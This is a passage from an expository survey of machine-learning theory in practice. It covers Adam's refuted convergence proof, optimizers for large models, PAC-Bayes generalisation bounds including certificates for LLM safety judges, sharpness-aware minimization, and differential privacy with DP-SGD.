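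Researchers also dispute what the counterexamples prove. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) points out that Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ first, then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those settings. Practitioners instead choose settings for a problem they already have. For a given problem, there are settings with which unmodified Adam converges, although *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) adds that in general it may not reach an exact critical point (where the gradient is zero). Reddi and colleagues had foreseen the need for problem-dependent settings, but objected that this would typically mean tuning every parameter separately. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) argues that separate tuning is unnecessary.

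### AMSGrad and the response of users

Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest vₜ so far instead of the current vₜ. In the example, AMSGrad divides all three gradients by 2.86, and x moves left to the correct answer. The method stores one more number per parameter than Adam.

In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found that the AMSGrad convergence proof was also flawed because it treated different hyperparameters as equal, and they supplied a corrected proof. Regret proofs still required β₁ to decay quickly until *A new regret analysis for Adam-type algorithms* (2020) proved a √T bound for AMSGrad with the constant β₁ that people use.

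In the 2018 experiments, AMSGrad did better than Adam on a small image-recognition network. Reddi and colleagues called the experiments preliminary, and few practitioners switched. Heilman and Mohanty give no usage figures but say that Adam still appears to be more widely used, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees. The training recipes they quote, for models from BERT to DeepSeek-V3, all use Adam or its variant AdamW.

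This is an unusually clear test of whether users relied on a proof. After the proof was refuted, they mostly kept using Adam as before, even though an easy fix was available. Some may never have heard about the error. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, still gives Adam a regret of order √T. People had adopted Adam for its performance, which the refutation did not change.

### Optimizers for large models in 2025 and 2026

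Adam-style optimizers are still the most common choice for training large language models, according to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a 2026 NVIDIA report by Khona, Vavre and colleagues. The usual version is AdamW, which also shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step, separately from the gradient update. AdamW fails on Heilman and Mohanty's example too.

Adam's main rivals treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Duchi and colleagues had derived a version of AdaGrad that tracks how the gradients of different parameters vary together, but it is impractical for large models because a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights would need a matrix of about 280 trillion entries. Shampoo approximates this method with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, L and R. L averages GGᵀ over time and R averages GᵀG, where G is the layer's gradient, and the update is L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).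 A variant called SOAP uses L and R to choose rotated coordinates, then runs Adam in them.

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. Instead of keeping L and R, it averages the gradients into a matrix M and then equalises M's singular values, the factors by which M stretches different directions. Singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all become roughly 1, so that no direction dominates the update. Khona and colleagues show that Shampoo without its averaging over time gives exactly this kind of update. Muon is therefore mathematically related to AdaGrad, although it also draws on separate work on spectral descent, which measures the size of a step by its singular values.

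Developers cite Muon's results as their reason for choosing it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, cites "faster convergence and improved training stability". DeepSeek used Muon for most of the model and kept AdamW for parts such as the embeddings, which turn words into numbers. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a set of Portuguese language models, describes a pilot run on 25 billion tokens (pieces of text). Gradient volatility was 0.077 with a mix of AdamW and Muon and 0.191 with AdamW alone, and the team adopted the mix. According to *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), two benchmark studies that tuned each optimizer also placed Muon among the strongest.

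Khona and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters. On the largest, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW while using batches twice as large. Muon averaged 63.5 on coding tests, compared with 59.0 for AdamW, but 80.8 on mathematics, compared with 84.0. In a separate comparison on a smaller model, SOAP did slightly better than Muon, but only after fixes to the standard code. Without them, training an 8-billion-parameter model diverged because SOAP's rotation relied on out-of-date gradients.

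### A source of designs

Even a correct version of Adam's theorem would not have covered neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives a network with different parameters and exactly the same loss. Averaging the two networks' parameters makes the two units identical and usually raises the loss, which could not happen if the loss were convex. Users who ignored the refutation therefore gave up no protection, so their indifference is weak evidence of how people treat guarantees that do apply to them.

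The proofs arguably mattered earlier, by shaping which designs people tried. A gradient can be rescaled in many ways, and the square root that Adam inherited came from the regret bound. The refutation also prompted new designs. Heilman and Mohanty say that concern about convergence partly motivated the later optimizers Yogi and AdaBound.

Researchers still use theory to design optimizers in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network, trained mostly with Muon. DeepSeek's researchers viewed Muon as gradient descent with a rescaling matrix, and saw that the standard version applies one matrix to all of a layer's attention heads, parallel units that often behave differently. They gave each head its own update, which worked better in their tests.

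The reply is convincing for AdaGrad but less so for Adam. RMSProp's moving average made the method suit neural networks but removed the property that AdaGrad's proof depends on. Practitioners also don't take their settings from the bounds. *How to Set β₁, β₂ in Adam* (2025) proves that β₂ = β₁² is the best choice for its regret bound when the gradient sequence does not depend on β₂. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, β₂ would be 0.81, but the language models above were trained with 0.95 or 0.999.

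## PAC-Bayes and other bounds on error for unseen data

Boosting's theorem limits training error, and the regret bounds behind Adam limit the loss that builds up during training. Neither directly limits a model's risk, its expected error on new data. Since the 1970s, theorists have worked to bound risk from the training data alone. Their bounds for large neural networks were vacuous until 2017. Some are now informative, but practitioners still measure error on a held-out set instead.

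### Uniform convergence

Training error usually understates risk, because the learner chose its rule to fit those very examples. The classical remedy is to bound the gap for all the rules in a class at once, so that the bound covers whichever rule the learner picks. Theorists call this uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in the class satisfies

|risk(h) − empirical risk(h)| ≤ B

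The size of B depends on how rich the class is. For a finite class, richness can be measured by the logarithm of the number of rules. For infinite classes, theorists often use the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points on a page in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. With VC dimension d and m training examples, B is of order √(d ln m / m). Another measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the rules in the class can match labels chosen by coin toss.

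In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that no bound of this kind could explain the success of neural networks. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, standard networks still reached a training loss near zero, and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. Dropout and weight decay, two common precautions against overfitting, did little to stop networks from memorising the random labels.

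If each image gets one of ten labels uniformly at random, every rule is wrong on 90% of new images. A network with no training errors then has a gap of 90 percentage points between training error and risk. Any bound on this gap that depends only on the class of networks, the training algorithm and the number of examples has the same value for random labels as for true ones, so it must be at least 90 percentage points in both cases, however well the network predicts the true labels of new images.

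### Bounds that grew with more data

That argument did not rule out bounds that depend on the trained network itself. Networks trained on true labels tend to have smaller weights and wider margins than networks trained on random labels, and in 2017 and 2018 several groups published bounds based on such quantities. A typical bound combined the spectral norms of the layers and divided the result by the margin and by √m. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input.

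Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter tested these bounds in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019). They trained five-layer networks on growing numbers of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. More data reduced the error on new images, but it also increased the spectral norms and moved the weights further from their starting values. These increases more than cancelled the division by √m, so the published bounds rose.

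Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that for some learning problems no uniform convergence bound can work, whatever measure of complexity it uses. In their example, each input has a few coordinates that carry a signal and many that carry random noise. A linear classifier trained on such data learns the signal, but it also absorbs the noise of every training example. The noise in a new example is unrelated to the absorbed noise, so the classifier's answer depends on the signal and is correct. But if someone reverses the sign of the noise in the training examples, the trained classifier gets all of those examples wrong, because the absorbed noise now outweighs the signal.

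The reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform bound has to hold for all rules on nearly all samples, so it has to cover this classifier on reversed data. The classifier's empirical risk there is 100% and its risk is close to zero, so B must be close to 100%.

They found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. More training data made the network more accurate on new points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, accuracy on the moved points was 0%. The decision boundary bulged around each training point, so the network gave the nearby parts of both spheres the same label. These bulges rarely affect new points, but they make a uniform bound vacuous.

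### Wilson's reply

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes that these results left deep learning unexplained and argues that suitable theory had existed for decades. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity measure how much a class of rules can fit, but Wilson says error on unseen data depends on which rules a learner prefers among those that fit.

Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial containing powers of x up to the 150th, fitted with a penalty that increases with the power. When the data are simple, the fitted curve is simple too. The same polynomial can also fit pure noise perfectly, as Zhang's networks can, yet nobody considers polynomials mysterious. Wilson considers PAC-Bayes bounds and their close relatives the suitable theory because they give each rule its own penalty. This penalty can be small for a network that has learned a real pattern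 and is large for one that has memorised random labels, so the bound can differ between Zhang's two cases.

This answers Zhang and colleagues, but Wilson does not discuss Nagarajan and Kolter, who extended their negative result to many PAC-Bayes bounds. The two positions are compatible, because Nagarajan and Kolter proved that such bounds fail on some learning problems, and the bounds may work on others. Also, many of the successful bounds apply to a compressed or noise-perturbed network, which may have lost the bulges that make the bounds fail.

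### The PAC-Bayes theorem

David McAllester published an early PAC-Bayes theorem in 1999. It involves two probability distributions over rules. The user fixes the prior, P, before seeing the data. Training produces the posterior, Q, which may depend on the data in any way. The theorem covers a model that draws a fresh rule from Q for each prediction.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a version by John Langford and Matthias Seeger. Let r̂ be the empirical risk averaged over rules drawn from Q, and r the risk averaged in the same way. With probability at least 1 − δ over m i.i.d. training examples, every Q satisfies

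kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1)

The terms are as follows.

- KL(Q ‖ P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules h drawn from Q. It is zero if training has left the prior unchanged, and it grows as Q concentrates on rules to which P gave little probability.
- ln(m/δ) is the cost of confidence. It is usually small: with 55,000 examples and δ = 0.025 it is about 15.
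- m − 1 comes from the sample size. Doubling the data roughly halves the right-hand side if the divergence stays the same.
- kl(r̂ ‖ r) measures how far apart the two error rates are. It equals r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)), and the bound on risk is the largest r that satisfies the inequality.

Since kl(r̂ ‖ r) is never less than 2(r − r̂)², there is also a simpler and slightly looser form:

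r ≤ r̂ + √[(KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))]

If Q puts all its probability on a single rule h, as when a developer deploys one fixed model, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). For a prior that treats N rules equally, this is ln N, the same term as in the PAC formula for a finite class. If the prior instead gives a rule with a b-bit description a probability of about 2^(−b), the divergence is about 0.69b, so the penalty depends on the length of the rule's description rather than the number of rules in the class. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is looser.

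### The first informative bounds for large networks

In 2001 Langford and Rich Caruana applied PAC-Bayes to networks with only two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy extended the idea to networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters. They used 55,000 MNIST images, and the networks' only task was to classify each digit as below five or not.

They first trained each network in the ordinary way, then replaced every weight with a bell curve and adjusted the curves' centres and widths to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was also a set of bell curves, centred on the network's random starting weights. Wide curves reduce the divergence but add noise that can increase the network's errors. The method therefore works well when the trained network lies in a "flat" region, where small changes to the weights add few errors.

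For a network with one layer of 600 hidden units, the divergence was 5,144, which makes the right-hand side of the theorem about 0.094. The noisy network's training error was 2.8%, and solving for r gives a bound of 16.1%. Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. By comparison, the best known upper limit on the VC dimension of the 600-unit network is 26 million, nearly 500 times the number of training images. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the same network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous, as it should, because random labels can't be predicted on unseen data.

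The bounds were still about five or six times the noisy networks' actual error rates on test images, which were 3.2% to 3.5%. They also applied only to the noisy networks, not to the original ones, which had error rates of 1.3% to 1.8%.

### Compression and language models

Later researchers mostly avoided the noise by using the length of a compressed file as the penalty. As Wilson describes it, one trains a model by any method, measures its training error and the size of its stored file, and puts both numbers into the formula. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression in 2022 to prove that a network with millions of parameters errs on at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images, with 95% confidence. Researchers have since obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of parameters. Some of these bounds get tighter as the model grows, because larger trained models can be easier to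 compress.

Fine-tuning makes short descriptions much easier to achieve. The base model existed before the fine-tuning data, so it can be part of the prior, and only the changes to it count towards the penalty. Developers often store these changes in an adaptor, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. The most popular kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), but ordinary LoRA adaptors are still far too large for these bounds, so researchers use tiny variants with a few dozen or a few hundred trainable numbers.

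Two papers from 2026 apply this method to tasks of practical interest. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies a common way of training models to reason, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model's answers are partly random, which the standard theorem does not allow for. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the randomness as a list of noise values drawn in advance. The prompt, the noise and the adaptor then fully determine the answer, so the usual argument works.

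They trained an ordinary LoRA adaptor for Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, then trained a tiny adaptor to imitate the result and rounded its numbers to five possible values. The tiny adaptors kept 84–97% of the larger ones' accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The guaranteed accuracy was 6–11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the base model's. These results cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, each with more than 400,000 training problems. Without the imitation step, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average, and with ordinary LoRA the bounds were vacuous.

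### Certificates for safety judges

The second paper, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026), concerns language models that check other models' output for harmful content. It certifies how often such a judge disagrees with human labels. The smallest adaptor in the paper, LoRA-GT, can use one trainable number per layer of the judge.

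Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the judges, has 32 layers. At 2 bits per number, the adaptor takes 64 bits. The numbers also need a scale, which sets the step size each unit represents. Earlier methods store a 16-bit scale for every layer, which brings the total to 576 bits. LoRA-GT uses one scale for all the layers, so the total is 80 bits.

Suppose this adaptor is trained on 792 examples and gets 20% of them wrong. The calculation has four steps:

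1. Encoding the length of the description adds 11 bits, which makes 91. Multiplying by ln 2 gives a divergence of 63.1.
2. The confidence term, slightly different from the one above, is ln((2 + √(2 × 792)) / 0.05), or about 6.7.
3. The sum, 69.8, divided by 792 gives a complexity term of 0.088.
4. The largest r for which kl(0.20 ‖ r) is at most 0.088 is 0.396.

The certificate therefore guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the judge errs on at most about 40% of new cases, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. A real certificate includes a few more bits, for items such as the random seed.

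The table shows the results for Qwen3Guard 8B, another judge, on four safety datasets. The certificates apply to LoRA-GT. For ordinary LoRA, the certified limit was 100% in every case.

| Data set | Training examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified limit, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
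| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

With 300,000 examples, the certificate is less than one point above the measured error, so the bound is now tight. But on all four data sets, the adaptor with the useful certificate makes more mistakes than the one without, so a developer must give up some accuracy to get the guarantee.

The certified error also counts a missed danger and a false alarm equally, so if only 5% of responses are harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error of 5%. The certificate applies only to the mix of prompts and responses from which the training sample was drawn. That mix can include attacks, as in Egida, which consists of attempts to trick models into harmful answers. But the certificate no longer holds if attackers change their methods, or if the operator changes the monitored model or its system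 prompt.

### Held-out data as a rival

The alternative is to count errors on a held-out set. If a fixed model has a given error on n held-out cases, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ

risk ≤ held-out error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.012, so a model that gets 5% of these cases wrong has a risk of at most 6.2%, with 95% confidence. A sharper inequality, based on the same kl as the PAC-Bayes theorem, lowers this to about 5.6%. The developer chose the model before looking at these cases, so the formula needs no term for complexity and works equally well for a model with a trillion parameters.

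Held-out data already gave tighter bounds than PAC-Bayes in 2017. Dziugaite and Roy report that it limited their networks' error to about 3%, compared with 16–22% for their own PAC-Bayes bounds. This did not undermine their purpose, which was to explain why networks generalise.

Lamb and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out bounds, which they computed by setting aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. When they set aside very little, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10% of the data on Egida (only 79 cases) and OpenAI Moderation, or about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other.

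Lamb and colleagues give two reasons to prefer their method anyway. One is that labelled safety data are scarce, and a PAC-Bayes certificate lets developers train on all of them. Their own results for one judge weaken this argument, because holding out a tenth of the data did no visible harm. The adaptors they chose by testing on that tenth had an average test error of 20.9%, compared with 21.7% for the ones they chose by certificate and trained on all the data.

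Reserving data also lets a developer use the more accurate adaptor. The researchers had set aside 196 further cases to measure test error on Egida. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to those cases gives the compact adaptor in the table an error limit of about 25%, well below its 36.0% certificate. Ordinary LoRA, which has no useful certificate, gets a limit of about 21%, even after a correction for reporting the best of six configurations.

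Their other reason is that a held-out bound cannot explain how simplicity affects generalisation, because it gives the same guarantee to a thousand-bit adaptor and a million-bit one if they make the same number of errors. That is a fair point about the purpose of the theory. But the link they find between short descriptions and tight certificates is weak evidence that simplicity affects generalisation, because the formula for the certificate includes description length. The longest adaptors had the lowest test error.

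Held-out data also have the advantage when conditions change. Lamb and colleagues say that an operator who changes the monitored model can recompute the certificate by running the judge on a labelled sample of the new outputs. But the judge did not learn from that sample, so the sample is a held-out set, and Hoeffding's inequality applies without a complexity penalty. Zhu and colleagues similarly prove that, for reasoning models, the compression penalty "drops out" when labelled data from a new source are available.

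PAC-Bayes certificates would be most useful where labels are too scarce to set aside even a hundred test cases. Zhu and colleagues hope that developers will one day obtain such a guarantee before deploying a specialised model. Both 2026 papers report experiments, and neither describes an operator relying on a certificate in practice.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

PAC-Bayes may have influenced practice more through a training method than through its bounds. In 2020 Pierre Foret and colleagues at Google introduced sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which looks for weights in a flat region of the loss. Each training step has three parts:

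1. Compute the gradient and move the weights a fixed small distance uphill, to a nearby point where the loss is higher.
2. Compute the gradient again at that point.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

Sharpness-aware minimization tries to lower the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Each step takes about twice as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

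Foret and colleagues took their motivation from a PAC-Bayes bound whose posterior, as in Dziugaite and Roy's work, is a bell curve around the trained weights. The bound contains the average loss under random changes to the weights. They replaced that average with the worst loss within distance ρ of the trained weights, which made the bound looser but suggested a practical algorithm. They replaced the remaining term, which grows with the size of the weights, with ordinary weight decay, and never needed the bound's numerical value.

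SAM often improves accuracy. Foret and colleagues used it to reduce the ImageNet error of ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, from 20.3% to 18.4%. In 2021 Xiangning Chen, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Boqing Gong found larger gains for vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. SAM made one such model, trained on ImageNet alone, 5.3 percentage points more accurate.

The bound does not seem to explain these gains, as Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion showed in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022). The original bound concerns random changes to the weights, so if the PAC-Bayes argument explained SAM's success, training with such changes should work well. It helped much less than SAM. The worst-case version of the bound uses the loss over the whole training set, but computing the uphill move from the whole set brought little or no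 benefit. SAM works best when each uphill move is computed from a small batch of examples, which the theorem does not explain.

Flatness is also an unreliable guide to error on unseen data. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the measured sharpness but none of the predictions. Wilson accepts this but maintains that flatness and generalisation are linked, because flat solutions are easier to compress. In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues compared many trained networks and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. In several cases the sharper networks did better on data from a new source.

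People have therefore adopted SAM for its performance. The theory was a source of an idea to try, much as a regret bound was the source of AdaGrad's square root. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber share the credit for that idea, because they had proposed searching for flat minima in 1997, two years before McAllester's theorem, on the grounds that flat solutions need fewer digits to describe.

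## Differential privacy: the definition and how a model is trained under it

Practitioners could ignore the theorems behind boosting, Adam and PAC-Bayes because they could measure how well a model works on a held-out set. No such test measures how much a published statistic or model reveals about the people in the data. An attack that fails today may succeed next year if the attacker finds a second data set to compare with the first. Differential privacy provably limits what any attacker can learn from one person's data.

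### Why removing names was not enough

Publishers of sensitive data used to alter a table until nobody in it seemed identifiable. Under a standard called k-anonymity, the publisher blurs or deletes details such as age and postcode until each person matches at least k − 1 others on those details. This can fail when someone combines two tables. Suppose two hospitals treat Jane for the same illness, and both publish k-anonymous tables. In the first, everyone with Jane's age and postcode has cancer or diabetes. In the second, everyone who matches her has cancer or asthma. Anyone who knows Jane's age and postcode, and that she went to both hospitals, can work out that she has cancer.

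*How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* recounts how Netflix released film ratings without names for a prize competition, and researchers matched some of them to ratings that people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database. This exposed those people's other ratings.

Publishing only totals can still reveal a person's data. If 412 patients have diabetes, and 411 do when Jane is left out, then Jane has diabetes. Adding a little noise to each total may not prevent this. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database with one secret bit for each of n people, where an attacker can ask for the approximate count in any group. They showed that the attacker can reconstruct almost the whole database unless the noise in each answer is at least of order √n.

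### The definition

In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that a data release should not let anyone determine a person's data more accurately than they could without the release. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, explains why no useful release can achieve this. If changing one record never affected the output, then changing every record in turn would still give the same output, so every database would produce the same result.

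Some leakage is therefore unavoidable, and the question is how to limit it. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues gave an answer in 2006, in a paper whose journal version is *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017). Their definition applies to the process that produces a release, not to the release itself. The process M must be random. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs. In its most widely used form, the definition requires that

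Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where the probability comes only from M's own randomness. With a small epsilon, every output is almost equally likely with or without any one person.

The original definition had no δ. Another 2006 paper, by Dwork and four co-authors, added it to allow a small probability that the promise fails. δ has to be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people, because a process that publishes one randomly chosen person's full record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. This example comes from OpenDP's *lecture 7 composition*.

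The definition limits only how much a person's own data can add to what an attacker learns. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. If a differentially private study shows that smokers often get lung disease, the attacker will conclude that Alice is at high risk, but would have concluded the same if she had not taken part. Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups, since finding them is the purpose of most studies.

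The guarantee is also weaker for a group than for one person. A process with an epsilon of 1 for one person has an epsilon of up to 5 for a family of five. The same applies to one patient with five records if the engineers defined neighbouring databases as differing in one record. They can protect all of a person's records as a unit, but this requires more noise. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) points out that the right unit for text is often unclear. One person's secret may appear in messages that several other people wrote.

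### Adding noise to a count

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is the Laplace mechanism. It adds random noise y with probability density

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|y|)

to a count, which makes small errors likely and large ones exponentially rare. Suppose the hospital publishes its number of diabetic patients with an epsilon of 1, and the result is 413.2. If Jane has diabetes, the true count is 412 and the noise was 1.2, which has a density of 0.151. If not, the true count is 411 and the noise was 2.2, with a density of 0.055. The first is e, or about 2.72, times the second, exactly the limit that the definition sets. For any published number, the ratio lies between 1/e and e.

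The noise exceeds 3 in either direction only 5% of the time, and it does not grow with the number of patients. It barely changes a count of 412 but could be larger than a count of 2. The mechanism needs someone trustworthy to hold the true data. If there is no such person, patients can randomise their own answers before handing them over, a survey technique from 1965. With 10,000 patients and the same epsilon, the count estimated from these randomised answers would have a standard deviation of about 96 instead of 1.4.

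For other statistics, the scale of the noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. If a company counts suggestions from customers who may each send up to five, the sensitivity is 5, and the noise must be five times as large as it would be if each customer could send only one.

### What epsilon means to an observer

Suppose an observer knows every record except one person's. When δ is zero, a release can multiply the observer's odds that the person is in the data, or that the person's record shows some illness, by at most e^ε. An observer who starts at even odds can therefore end with a probability of at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε)).

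| Epsilon | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At an epsilon of 8, the theorem allows an attacker to become nearly certain, although a real attacker may learn much less from a person's record. The limits do not cover what an observer learns about people in general. Someone who learned from the study that smokers often get lung disease could raise their odds that Alice, who smokes, is ill by more than a factor of e^ε, whether or not the study included her.

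*Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) suggests calculating epsilon from a limit on the observer's belief. If an observer who knows all the other records starts at even odds, keeping their belief to 90% or less requires an epsilon of at most ln 9, or about 2.2. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) also calculates epsilon from a limit on the adversary's odds, but lets an agency choose different limits for adversaries with different prior beliefs.

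### Building systems from private parts

Two properties of the definition make it practical for engineers. The first is immunity to post-processing, which means that no calculation on a private output can make it less private unless the calculation uses the original data again. The hospital can round 413.2 to 413 or use it in a forecast without further privacy analysis.

The other property is composition. If one release has an epsilon of ε₁ and another has ε₂, the two together have an epsilon of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This is because the two releases use independent noise, so the probability of a given pair of outputs is the product of their probabilities. One person's data can change the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can change the product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The rule still holds if an analyst chooses the second question after seeing the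 first answer, or if two hospitals with some of the same patients publish separately. k-anonymity has no such rule, which is why Jane's two hospitals could expose her.

With these properties, an engineer can divide a private sum by a private count to get a private average, and add the two epsilons to get the average's epsilon. If the hospital answers the same question 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the answers reduces the standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.14, which reveals the true count. By composition, those 100 answers have a total epsilon of 100. Engineers therefore set a budget for total epsilon and stop answering questions when they reach it.

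### Private gradient descent

A trained model is also a release, and it can reveal its training data. One could train it normally and add noise to the finished parameters. But nobody has a useful limit on how much one example can change the parameters of a neural network, so the noise would have to be large enough to ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, refined earlier work that adds noise during training instead. Each step of their method, usually called DP-SGD, works as follows:

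1. Pick a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the model's parameters in the opposite direction, as in ordinary gradient descent.
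5. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop training before it exceeds the budget.

In one experiment, Abadi and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with C = 4 for each layer, σ = 4 and batches of 600. If an unusual image had a gradient of length 10, clipping would reduce it to 4. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 16, so it hides the contribution of a single image. But if the gradients of all 600 images point in the same direction, their sum after clipping can reach 2,400, so the model can still learn patterns that many images share.

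In the privacy proof, clipping limits the sensitivity of the sum to C, and the noise then makes each step differentially private. Gaussian noise always needs a δ above zero, because the ratio of two shifted bell curves has no upper limit in the tails. Random batches reduce the privacy loss further, since an example with a 1% chance of being in a batch usually has no effect on that step. Composition adds up the privacy loss from all the steps. Post-processing can't weaken the guarantee, so the developer can then publish all the parameters and let anyone query the model without limit.

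Adding the epsilons of thousands of steps gives a very loose bound on the total epsilon. Abadi and colleagues' main theoretical contribution was a tighter method, the moments accountant. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without one person's data. This loss varies with the noise and is rarely close to its worst value in every step. The accountant tracks averages of e^(λ × loss) for many values of λ, adds their logarithms across steps, and converts the totals into an epsilon.

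For 10,000 steps with σ = 4, a 1% sampling rate and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier composition theorem gave an epsilon of 9.34, while the moments accountant gave 1.26. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts at even odds on whether an example was in the training data can become at most 78% sure under the new bound, compared with 99.99% under the old one, although the training program is the same. Later papers improved the analysis again, according to *Adversary Instantiation* (2021). Better proofs matter in practice here, as they did not for Adam, because developers use the theorem to choose how much noise to add and how long to train.

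The privacy proof assumes nothing about the data. By contrast, PAC learning needs i.i.d. examples, AdaBoost's bound needs weak rules that beat random guessing, and Adam's theorem needed convex losses. Clipping limits the size of each example's gradient, which is the only limit the privacy proof needs, and it does so for any data. The guarantee holds even if the attacker chose every example except the one being protected.

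The guarantee holds only if the program does what the proof assumes. Abadi and colleagues assumed that each example enters each batch independently at random, but for efficiency they shuffled the data and cut it into batches, as many other implementations do. Their proof does not strictly cover this. Developers also have to count the privacy loss from trying different settings, and the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes DP-SGD as highly sensitive to its settings.

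### The cost in accuracy and computation

The theorem does not guarantee any level of accuracy. On handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy with an epsilon of 8, 95% with 2 and 90% with 0.5, compared with 98.3% without privacy. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell from about 80% without privacy to 73% with an epsilon of 8.

The loss can be much larger for language models. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for two models with about a billion parameters each. One is VaultGemma, which *VaultGemma* (2025) presents as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. In the AG test, the model sorts news stories by topic. In MNLI, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

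| Model and test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private, epsilon 3 | Private, epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AG | 90.1% | 75.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MNLI | 79.5% | 46.2% | 48.3% |
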